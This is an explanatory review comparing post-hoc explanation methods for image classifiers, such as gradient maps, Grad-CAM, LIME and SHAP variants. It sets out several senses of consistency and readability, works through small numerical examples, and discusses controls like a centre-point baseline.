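# Comparing post-hoc explanation methods for image classifiers on readability and consistency

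## What is compared, and what readability and consistency mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed list. Post-hoc explanation methods take a trained classifier and, without changing it, estimate which parts of a picture a given score depended on. Their output is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. Engineers use these heatmaps to find classifiers that reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) describes how people who read breast scans take a heatmap that highlights the lesion as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer.

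Such methods often give different heatmaps for the same picture. To choose between them, people ask whether a person can read the map (readability) and whether the map stays the same when it should (consistency). Both words have several meanings, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from confusing those meanings.

### The classifier and the map

A convolutional classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, each containing filters, which are small grids of numbers learned in training (often three by three). The layer slides each filter across its input, multiplies the filter's numbers by the input values beneath them at every position, and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, whose values are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers take earlier feature maps as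 input, so their filters respond to larger arrangements such as an ear or a stretch of fur. Feature maps usually shrink from layer to layer, so the late ones capture more complex patterns but locate them less precisely. A final step combines the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score. For a photograph of a dog on grass, a good classifier gives "dog" the highest score.

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of the picture a number for its importance to one of those scores. "Importance" means different things in different methods. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations in *Saliency Cards*. They contrast a method that marks a minimal set of pixels needed for a confident, correct prediction with LIME, whose numbers are the coefficients of a simple stand-in model. Two maps can therefore differ without either being wrong.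 *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) points out that any map can at best show where the relevant information lies, not how the network uses it. A bright patch on the dog's head could equally come from a classifier that responds to the shape of the ears or one that responds to brown fur.

A gradient map of the dog photograph shows how steeply the class score changes with each pixel. It tends to look like scattered bright dots, denser around the head, with a few on the lawn. Grad-CAM uses a late layer's feature maps and gives a smooth blob over the dog's head and chest. LIME works with superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and often outlines the most important few, such as an ear, the muzzle and perhaps a strip of grass.

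Other maps use red and blue, as SHAP maps often do. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) explain in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* that red in their LIME maps marks patches whose presence raises the predicted score, and blue marks patches whose presence lowers it. Blue grass would then mean that the "dog" score rises when some neutral colour covers the grass, not that the classifier ignored the grass. Comparisons often leave out the negative part of the map; Jaheen, for instance, scored only the positive part.

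Much of the visual difference between maps comes from how many separate values they contain. A gradient map of a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 values, one for each pixel. The Grad-CAM maps in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) have 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate the fingers of a signing hand. Re Depaolini and Hasson capped LIME at 150 superpixels for an image of the same size, so each superpixel covered more than 300 pixels on average. A Grad-CAM map looks smooth because it is a small grid stretched to the size of the image, so its soft edges don't show where the classifier's evidence stops.

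### Consistency

At least five comparisons go by this name.

| Sense | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun consistency | Image, network, method | Only the method's random draws |
| Input stability | Network, method, prediction | The image, slightly |
| Retraining consistency | Image, task, method | The network's random seed, amount of training or architecture |
| Cross-method agreement | Image, network, prediction | The method |
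| Within-class similarity | Network, method, class | The whole image |

Authors use "consistency" for different properties, so two papers can both report high consistency but have measured different things. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) use "consistency" for how similar explanations are across repeated runs on the same input and model, and "continuity" for how similar they are after small changes to the input. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "consistency" for similarity after small changes to the image, such as a different X-ray dose or a slight rotation, and gives "stability" and "robustness" as synonyms.

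Rerun consistency is the narrowest sense of consistency. A method with no random step, such as a plain gradient map, has it automatically, so a perfect score is not evidence of a better method. LIME and SHAP commonly sample at random and can give a different map each time. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a radiologist who worried about this variation because a small area of an image can decide a diagnosis. A model developer in the same study welcomed it as a way to find several possible reasons for one prediction. However, two LIME runs with too few samples will differ even when the classifier relies on a single patch, so different maps don't necessarily reflect different reasons.

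Input stability requires the map to stay the same only when the change to the input leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged. If a little noise changes the prediction from "dog" to "wolf", the map should change too.

Retraining consistency is more contentious, because it is an open question whether maps from separately trained networks should match. Re Depaolini and Hasson measured it both within and between architectures. They trained the output layers of each of six networks ten times to predict how authentic people find an image, then compared each network's ten maps pair by pair and the average maps between architectures. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists implementation invariance, the principle that two models should get the same explanation if they give the same output for every possible input. Retrained networks rarely meet that condition,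 because they agree on most labels but not on every input. Dembinsky and colleagues reject outright the requirement that maps match, because different networks can reach the same answer in different ways. A low consistency score may therefore reflect a real difference between networks.

Agreement between methods has a similar weakness as evidence, because methods that share an assumption can agree and all be wrong. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong, since they may measure different kinds of importance.

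The loosest sense of consistency is within-class similarity, meaning that predictions of the same class should have similar explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) includes this under robustness. For images, the comparison has to be between parts, such as one dog's head with another's, because the dog's position in the frame varies between photographs. It would be a warning sign if the explanations highlighted identical pixel positions across a hundred dog photographs.

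### Putting a number on similarity

Each of these senses needs a measure of how alike two maps are. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the area that two marked regions share by the area they cover together. If the dog photograph is divided into 100 equal squares and two maps each mark 20, with 10 in common, the maps cover 30 squares together. Their IoU is 10/30, or 0.33, although half of each region matches. Two regions of 20 squares chosen at random would share about 4 and cover 36, so the baseline for judging the 0.33 is an IoU of about 0.11.

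Rank correlation compares orderings and needs no marked region. Suppose two maps rank five equal-sized parts of the photograph by importance:

| Part | Rank in map A | Rank in map B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 2 |
| Body | 2 | 1 |
| Legs | 3 | 3 |
| Grass | 4 | 5 |
| Sky | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's version takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each part and computes 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of parts. Here the squared differences add up to 4, which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). A drawback of using the measure on thousands of pixels is that the order of near-zero background pixels, which is mostly noise, counts along with the order of the pixels on the dog.

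A different problem with IoU is that it depends on the threshold used to turn each map into a region. With the same two maps, keeping only the top part selects the head in A and the body in B, for an IoU of 0. Keeping the top two selects the same pair in both, for an IoU of 1. Keeping the top four gives three shared parts out of five, for an IoU of 0.6. Re Depaolini and Hasson deal with this by using three thresholds, the top 5%, 15% and 25% of each map. Larger regions also score higher by chance, and random regions of those sizes would have IoUs of roughly 0.03, 0.08 and 0.14.

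Comparing maps at one fixed threshold has misled a research field before. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) re-examined training schemes meant to improve on class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. On a photograph of a duck, CAM's map peaked on the face, while two of the newer schemes spread their maps over the body. The IoUs did not differ much at each map's best threshold, although the wider spread can look like progress at a single fixed one.

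The shape of a map can bias a score in the same way. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit when the highest value of its map lies on the annotated object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined a common implementation, which counts a hit if any pixel tied for the maximum lies on the object. A pixel-level map usually has one pixel at the maximum, whereas a superpixel map has a whole patch of hundreds or thousands. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that here uses superpixels.

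### Readability

Researchers measure readability in three ways, and the results need not agree.

Measures of computed simplicity use only the map. Dembinsky and colleagues collect several, including the number of pixels above a threshold, the size of the compressed file, the smallest box that encloses the marked region, and the summed differences between neighbouring pixels, as well as statistics such as entropy and the Gini index. These measures are repeatable and take little compute, but they rely on the assumption that smaller or smoother maps are easier for people to read, which none of them tests.

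In rating studies, people score how clear or convincing a map is. But a viewer who sees the dog highlighted may rate the map highly because the answer looks right. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite findings that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background.

Task performance is a harder test, in which viewers use the map to, for example, predict what the classifier will do with a new picture or notice that it has made a mistake. This comes closest to measuring what readability is for, since viewers can find a map pleasant to look at and still learn nothing from it.

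Not all users want the simplest map. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, including a computational biologist who wanted as few marked features as possible because colleagues had to check each one by hand. Another interviewee, who developed explanation methods, wanted to see every relevant feature and worried that a sparse map would hide a spurious one. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common either preference is, but they are enough to show that no single ranking by simplicity suits everyone.

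Display choices also matter because software often rescales each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. The maps for the dog photograph and a nearly blank wall then both show a bright spot, even if the values in the wall's map are tiny.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what drives the classifier's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict ideal in which the map identifies all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Plausibility is how well a map matches the regions a person would point to.

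A map can be faithful to the classifier and still look wrong to a viewer if the classifier has learned a shortcut. Suppose that nearly all the dogs in the training pictures stood on lawns, and the classifier relies on the grass. A faithful map would mark the grass and look wrong, while a map that marked the dog would look right but hide the fault. When a map looks wrong, a viewer who has only the map cannot tell whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault.

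Real datasets contain such shortcuts. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from information outside it. On such data, the overlap between an explanation and a doctor's outline measures how well the two agree, but does not show what the classifier used.

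Faithfulness to the classifier is separate from consistency and readability. A method can consistently produce the same unfaithful map, and a faithful map may be hard to read if the classifier uses scattered cues. Boggust and colleagues argue that faithfulness is too broad to be a single goal, since methods commonly pass some tests of it and fail others. They ask instead whether the map responds properly to changes in the input, the class and the model.

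### The map that always marks the centre

A method that ignores the classifier and marks a disc in the middle of every picture would be easy for anyone to read. It would give the same disc on every run, after any amount of noise, for every retrained network and for every picture of a dog. It would have perfect consistency in four of the five senses and excellent computed simplicity, but it would carry no information about the classifier.

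The disc also does well on real benchmarks, because the subject of a photograph is often near the middle. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports surprisingly high accuracy for pointing at the centre. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the pointing game, gives figures for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs. The centre hit the named object 69.5% of the time, averaged over categories. On one of the networks, layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards through the layers, scored 68.1%, and a gradient map scored 78.6%. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and other categories in the frame, the centre dropped to 42.6% and the gradient map to 59.8%. The gap between these two nearly doubled, so the easy pictures in the full set had made them look more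 alike than they are.

Results are similar when boxes are drawn around the marked regions. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* counts a box as a success if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. CAM succeeded on 63.5% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, averaged over three networks. A blurred spot at the centre, made without looking at the image, succeeded on 52.5%, only 11 points less.

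Comparisons therefore need controls, and the right control depends on the claim. Jaheen's study of mammograms uses several. One is the hit rate of a randomly placed peak, calculated for each image. Another is a filter that marks small bright spots without any classifier, which shows how much of a result the image alone accounts for. A third uses the same networks with random numbers in place of their learned weights, which shows whether a result requires training.

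A weak control can make a method look better than it is. In the Bangla sign language study, deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them made the predicted probability fall about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. This is better evidence than a good-looking overlay, but deleting from the centre outwards would have been a harder baseline to beat, since it would probably also outperform random deletion wherever the hand is near the middle of the frame. Scores can be even more misleading than this. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

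For consistency, the natural control is a change that should alter the map, such as moving the dog to the corner of the frame, explaining the tennis ball prediction instead of the dog prediction, or scrambling the network's weights. A useful method gives a different map in each case, whereas the disc stays in the same place.

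## How gradient maps, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP choose their regions

Each of these methods measures how the class score for an image would change if something were different. For gradient maps, the difference is in the brightness of one pixel; for Grad-CAM, in the strength of a feature map in a late layer; and for LIME and SHAP, in whether a whole patch is present. Most of the differences between the maps follow from this choice of what to vary.

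### Three regions and one score

Suppose that an image has three regions, A, B and C, each either shown (1) or hidden (0), and that the class score is

score = 0.6*A* + 0.3*ABC*

In the dog photograph, A might be the head, which scores 0.6 by itself. B and C might be the body and legs, which add 0.3 only when the whole dog is visible, so the full image scores 0.9.

Occlusion, the most obvious way to measure importance, hides one region at a time and records the drop in the score. Hiding the head lowers the score by 0.9, and hiding the body or the legs lowers it by 0.3. The three drops add up to 1.5, more than the score itself, because each one includes the joint 0.3. Showing one region at a time on a blank image gives 0.6, 0 and 0, which leaves out the joint 0.3. Both sets of numbers are correct. Occlusion measures how much of the score depends on each region, while the second method measures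 the score each region produces alone.

Occlusion can miss duplicate evidence. If either of the dog's ears is enough for a full score, hiding one ear doesn't change the score, so both ears get zero importance.

### Plain gradients

A gradient lists how fast the class score changes as each input value changes. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass from the class score through the layers.

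Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to a given image *I*₀ its score *S* behaves roughly like one:

*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

The procedure has three steps.

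1. Run the image through the network and pick a class score.
2. Backpropagate from that score to get a slope for every pixel in each colour channel (red, green and blue).
3. Drop the signs and keep the largest of the three values at each pixel: *M* = max(|*w*red|, |*w*green|, |*w*blue|).

These steps don't link a pixel to its neighbours, so the map looks like scattered dots. Simonyan and colleagues needed a separate program to turn the dots into an object. It estimated the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the map and the background's colours from the lowest 30%, then divided up the rest of the image by colour. The maps they published are averages over ten cropped and mirrored copies of each image.

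A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can be zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input *x* and the score 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). ReLU, which most convolutional networks apply after each layer, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The score rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, although returning *x* to 0 would reduce the score to 0. Similarly, when a network is already certain of its answer, the slope can be zero for pixels that the answer depends on.

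The plain gradient has no random step, but the map depends on whether the signs are kept and whether the gradient is taken from the class probability or the raw score. The last choice matters because the probability of "dog" also rises when the score for "wolf" falls. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. This removes much of the speckle but makes the map depend on random draws and a chosen noise level. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. Many people average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed version.

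### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation changes one rule in the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a signal passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive when the image went through. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the condition that the signal itself must be positive:

- plain gradient: pass the signal *R* if the input was positive, otherwise pass 0
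- Guided Backpropagation: pass *R* if the input was positive and *R* > 0, otherwise pass 0

When a ReLU has a positive input and receives a backpropagated gradient of −0.4, the plain gradient method passes on −0.4, while Guided Backpropagation passes on zero. A negative gradient means that the unit's activity lowers the class score, so Guided Backpropagation removes evidence against the class at every layer.

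This makes the maps sparse. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if it connects to the output through a path where every unit is active and every slope is positive. Many pixels have no such path and get exactly zero. The remaining pixels tend to look like a line drawing of edges and textures. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) compares the two methods on ResNet34, a 34-layer network, and reports that the guided version produces fewer high-scoring pixels and a slightly sharper picture.

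The guided map is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. It can also look much the same for different classes. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows nearly identical guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The maps also change little when random numbers replace the network's weights, so a crisp outline of a dog is weak evidence that the classifier used the dog.

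### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat stretches like the one in their example. It uses slopes from a whole series of images between the real one, *x*, and a baseline, *x*′, which is usually black. For pixel *i* and score *F*, the formula is

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

In practice, this means fading the photograph in from black in small steps, computing the gradient at each step, averaging the gradients, and multiplying each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and 0 between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score.

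The values that integrated gradients assigns to all pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise checking it. The check detects when too few steps were used, but it is weak evidence that the total is divided correctly among the pixels. Sarpong and Commey show that any smooth path from the baseline to the image gives the correct total, but different paths divide it differently.

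Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight route by arguing that it is the only single route that always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of alternatives. These arguments do not determine which baseline to use.

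Integrated Gradients maps are still speckled, because each pixel has its own value, but multiplying by the difference from the baseline makes the photograph visible in the map. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, so the method cannot mark a black nose however much the classifier relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues say that an image of random noise would also represent the absence of objects, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason based on appearance. A noise baseline would also make the map depend on a random draw. With a fixed baseline and number of steps, the map is the same every time.

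### Grad-CAM

For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between capturing complex patterns and keeping spatial detail. Here, *A*¹, *A*² and so on are that layer's feature maps, each with *Z* cells, and *y* is the class score before it is converted to a probability.

1. Compute the slope of *y* with respect to every cell, and average the slopes over each feature map to get one weight per map: *αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*, summed over all cells (*i*, *j*).
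2. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative totals with zero: *L* = ReLU(Σ *αₖAᵏ*), summed over all maps *k*.
3. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image by blending the values of neighbouring cells.

In a small example of Grad-CAM, a layer has a two-by-two grid and two feature maps. One map responds to fur, with values of 4 and 2 in the top cells and 0 in both bottom cells. The other responds to grass, with values of 0 and 1 at the top and 3 in both bottom cells. If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 for fur and −0.2 for grass, the weighted totals are 2 and 0.8 at the top and −0.6 in both bottom cells. The ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, so the heatmap highlights the fur but doesn't show that the grass counted against "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because negative cells are likely to belong to other objects, and leaving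 it out made the method worse at locating the target object.

The heatmap's resolution depends on the network. VGG and AlexNet, the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, have a 14 by 14 grid in the last convolutional layer. A network that shrinks a 224-pixel image 32-fold has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A cell in a late layer also responds to an area much wider than its own square, so the evidence behind a bright cell may lie partly outside it.

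Averaging the slopes can also lose information. If a feature map raises the score in the left half of the image and lowers it equally in the right half, its weight is zero and it drops out of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason but produces somewhat less smooth maps. The averaging does no harm in one kind of network, where each class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as the older CAM method, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU, and before the ReLU the cells add up to the score, excluding any fixed offset. In other networks the weights are only a linear approximation.

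Grad-CAM has no random step, and the main choice is which layer to use. In the residual networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the maps became much less specific to the class at earlier layers. The researchers also propose Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The result looks sharp and specific to the class, but its fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation and has the same weaknesses.

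### LIME

LIME treats the classifier as a black box and fits a simple model to its scores for altered copies of the image. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the steps and default settings.

1. Divide the image into superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each, a virtual coin toss decides whether to show or hide each superpixel. Hidden ones get their own mean colour.
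3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original, exp(−(1 − √*s*)² / (2 × 0.25²)), where *s* is the share of superpixels shown.
5. Fit the weighted sum *β*₀ + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + … to the scores, where each *z* is 1 if its superpixel is shown and 0 if not. The fit minimises the weighted squared error plus a small penalty on large coefficients.
6. Outline the superpixels with the highest positive coefficients, usually five.

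In LIME, quickshift draws the patch outlines before the classifier scores any altered copies of the image. The outlines look like deliberate drawings of parts because they follow changes of colour. The number of outlined patches is a display setting, so the picture shows five whether the classifier relies on one patch or fifty.

LIME's results vary between runs because it chooses at random which superpixels to hide in each copy of the image. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. However, the number of copies their proof requires for a given precision rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so the proof gives little assurance about a run with 1,000 copies.

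The three-region example has only eight possible copies, so no sampling is needed. With equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient is the average score with the region shown minus the average score with it hidden. The four copies that show A score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.675, and the four that hide it score 0. For B, the averages are 0.375 and 0.3. LIME therefore gives A, B and C coefficients of 0.675, 0.075 and 0.075. The fitted model predicts 0.75 for the full image, not 0.9, because a linear model cannot match all eight scores exactly.

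LIME's explanations are meant to be local, but its default weights give a copy with half of its superpixels hidden about half the weight of the original. In the example, these defaults, which few users ever look at, change the results to roughly 0.764, 0.164 and 0.164, more than doubling the figures for B and C.

The position of the superpixel boundaries matters even more. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a classifier that detects a fixed shape only when all of it is present. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it is spread over *p* superpixels and the weights are nearly equal, each gets about 1/2^(*p*−1), or a half for two superpixels and a quarter for three. The coefficient halves even when only a sliver of the shape falls in a second superpixel. An ear could therefore drop out of the top five because quickshift cut it in two, with no change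 in the classifier.

### Shapley values and the versions of SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are regions of the image. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score rises as each appears. A region's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For *M* regions, it is

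*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of regions that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of regions in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the score with only that set shown.

Three regions can appear in six orders. B adds 0.3 to the score if it comes last, which happens in two of the six orders, and nothing otherwise. So its value is 0.1, and C's is the same. A always adds 0.6, and another 0.3 if it comes last, so its value is 0.7. The three values add up to 0.9, the full score.

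Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a family of methods for computing Shapley values for classifiers. They prove that, for a fixed way of hiding regions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. First, the values plus the score with everything hidden must add up to the model's score. Second, a feature that is already missing must get a value of zero. Third, a region's value must not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible. They call this third condition consistency, but consistency in this sense does not imply that two SHAP runs will agree.

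Exact SHAP values are hard to compute because they need the score for every combination of regions, which means 8 scores for three regions but more than a thousand trillion for 50. Software called "SHAP" therefore uses several shortcuts, which produce quite different maps.

| Version | What gets a value | What varies or is random | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Superpixels | Which combinations it tries | Flat patches with colour boundaries |
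| Partition | Nested rectangles | Nothing, once the splits and the fill are fixed | Blocks of different sizes |
| DeepSHAP | Pixels | The choice of reference images | Speckle in two colours |
| GradientSHAP | Pixels | Reference images and points along the way | Speckle in two colours |

**KernelSHAP** is LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee show that the same linear fit returns exact Shapley values if it includes every combination, has no penalty, and weights a copy with *s* of *M* regions shown by

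(*M* − 1) / (C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*))

Here C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to pick *s* regions out of *M*. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is shown, which forces the fitted model to match those two scores exactly. With three regions, the other six copies all have a weight of 1/3, so KernelSHAP differs from equal-weight LIME only in matching those two scores exactly. This changes the answer from 0.675, 0.075 and 0.075 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. For a real image, the program can try only a sample of combinations, so its results vary between runs much as LIME's do.

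The partition version of SHAP cuts the image into halves instead of superpixels, cuts those in half, and keeps splitting the blocks that affect the score most until it runs out of its budget of classifier runs. Because it adds or removes each block as a whole, the results are Owen values, a relative of Shapley values that depends on the grouping. In the three-region example, putting B and C in one block gives A, B and C values of 0.75, 0.075 and 0.075. Putting A and B together gives 0.675, 0.075 and 0.15, so C gets twice as much as B although the two have identical roles in the formula. The cutting scheme also produces the straight edges and right angles in these maps.

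**DeepSHAP** builds on DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image, instead of gradients, back through the network's layers. Lundberg and Lee state that this approximates SHAP values if the inputs are independent of each other and the network is linear. A single ReLU breaks the linearity assumption. For example, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is 2 at *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1. With zeros as the reference, the Shapley values split this score into 1.5 and 0.5, while DeepLIFT splits it into about 1.33 and 0.67.

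**GradientSHAP** is Integrated Gradients with a random baseline. It repeatedly draws a reference image *x*′ from the data and a random fraction *α* of the way from *x*′ to the real image *x*, then averages the product (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ*. Using many references avoids treating black pixels specially, but the map depends on which references the program drew and how many.

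A paper that reports only that "SHAP" did well or badly has therefore left out most of what a reader needs to know.

### What stands in for a hidden region

A classifier needs a complete image, so hiding a region means replacing it with something else. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define the ideal as the classifier's average score over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given what remains visible. This average is hard to compute for photographs, so the usual shortcut is a single fill, such as black, grey, a blur or a mean colour.

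LIME's default fill is the mean colour of the superpixel. For a patch of grass in the image of the dog on the lawn, that colour is green, so a "hidden" patch still looks much like lawn. If a classifier depends on the grass, its score may barely change, and the grass gets a coefficient near zero. Garreau and Mardaoui note this risk for any superpixel that resembles its own fill. In the three-region example, suppose that hiding B has no effect because the fill looks like B. The score becomes 0.6*A* + 0.3*AC*, and both Shapley values and equal-weight LIME give 0.75 for A, 0 for B and 0.15 for C. B has disappeared from the explanation and C's share has risen, although the classifier has not changed.

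A black fill removes the grass, but it leaves dark holes with sharp edges that were probably absent from the network's training images, and the score may drop because of the holes. The choice of fill can also change how much the scores vary. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) tried both fills on a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, divided into 84 superpixels. The copies filled with black had scores across the whole range, but most of those filled with the mean colour scored near the top, which left LIME little variation to explain.

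Integrated Gradients has the same difficulty with its baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the score *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, because only that input differs from the baseline. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM don't remove anything, so they need no fill but can miss what would happen if a region were absent.

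### Different answers to the same example

The table shows the results for 0.6*A* + 0.3*ABC*. For the two gradient methods, each region can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of being only on or off. Grad-CAM is missing because the example has no feature maps.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Showing one region alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
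| Plain gradient at the full image | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, from all hidden | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| LIME, all eight copies, equal weights | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.825 |
| LIME, all eight copies, default weights | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 1.092 |

All of these rows are correct. The gradient measures the effect of small changes to the full image, Shapley values average each region's effect over the ways of assembling the image, and LIME's coefficients are the best linear fit to the model's scores on many partly hidden copies. All but one of the methods rank A first and B and C equal second, and the exception gives B and C zero. A comparison of rankings would therefore find almost perfect agreement, even though B's share of the total ranges from zero to a fifth.

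Integrated Gradients and Shapley values match in this case but not always. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Along the straight path from the baseline to the actual values, the first input is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients assigns it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the score at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the preference for one result over the other as somewhat subjective.

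### How LIME relates to Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

LIME switches patches on and off, and Integrated Gradients adds up slopes, yet for a simple enough classifier they give the same result. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of pixel values *x* multiplied by fixed numbers *λ*. LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is then

Σ *λᵤ* (*xᵤ* − fill*ᵤ*), summed over the pixels *u* in the superpixel

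This equals the sum of the Integrated Gradients values over the superpixel if Integrated Gradients uses LIME's fill image as its baseline. The proof assumes a very large number of copies and no penalty on large coefficients.

For classifiers that are smooth but not linear, the link is an experimental finding. Garreau and Mardaoui took 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied. They calculated the IoU between LIME's top five superpixels and the top five ranked by summed Integrated Gradients.

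| Network | Images | IoU of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 (88 layers) | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 (121 layers) | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 (159 layers) | ImageNet | 0.35 |

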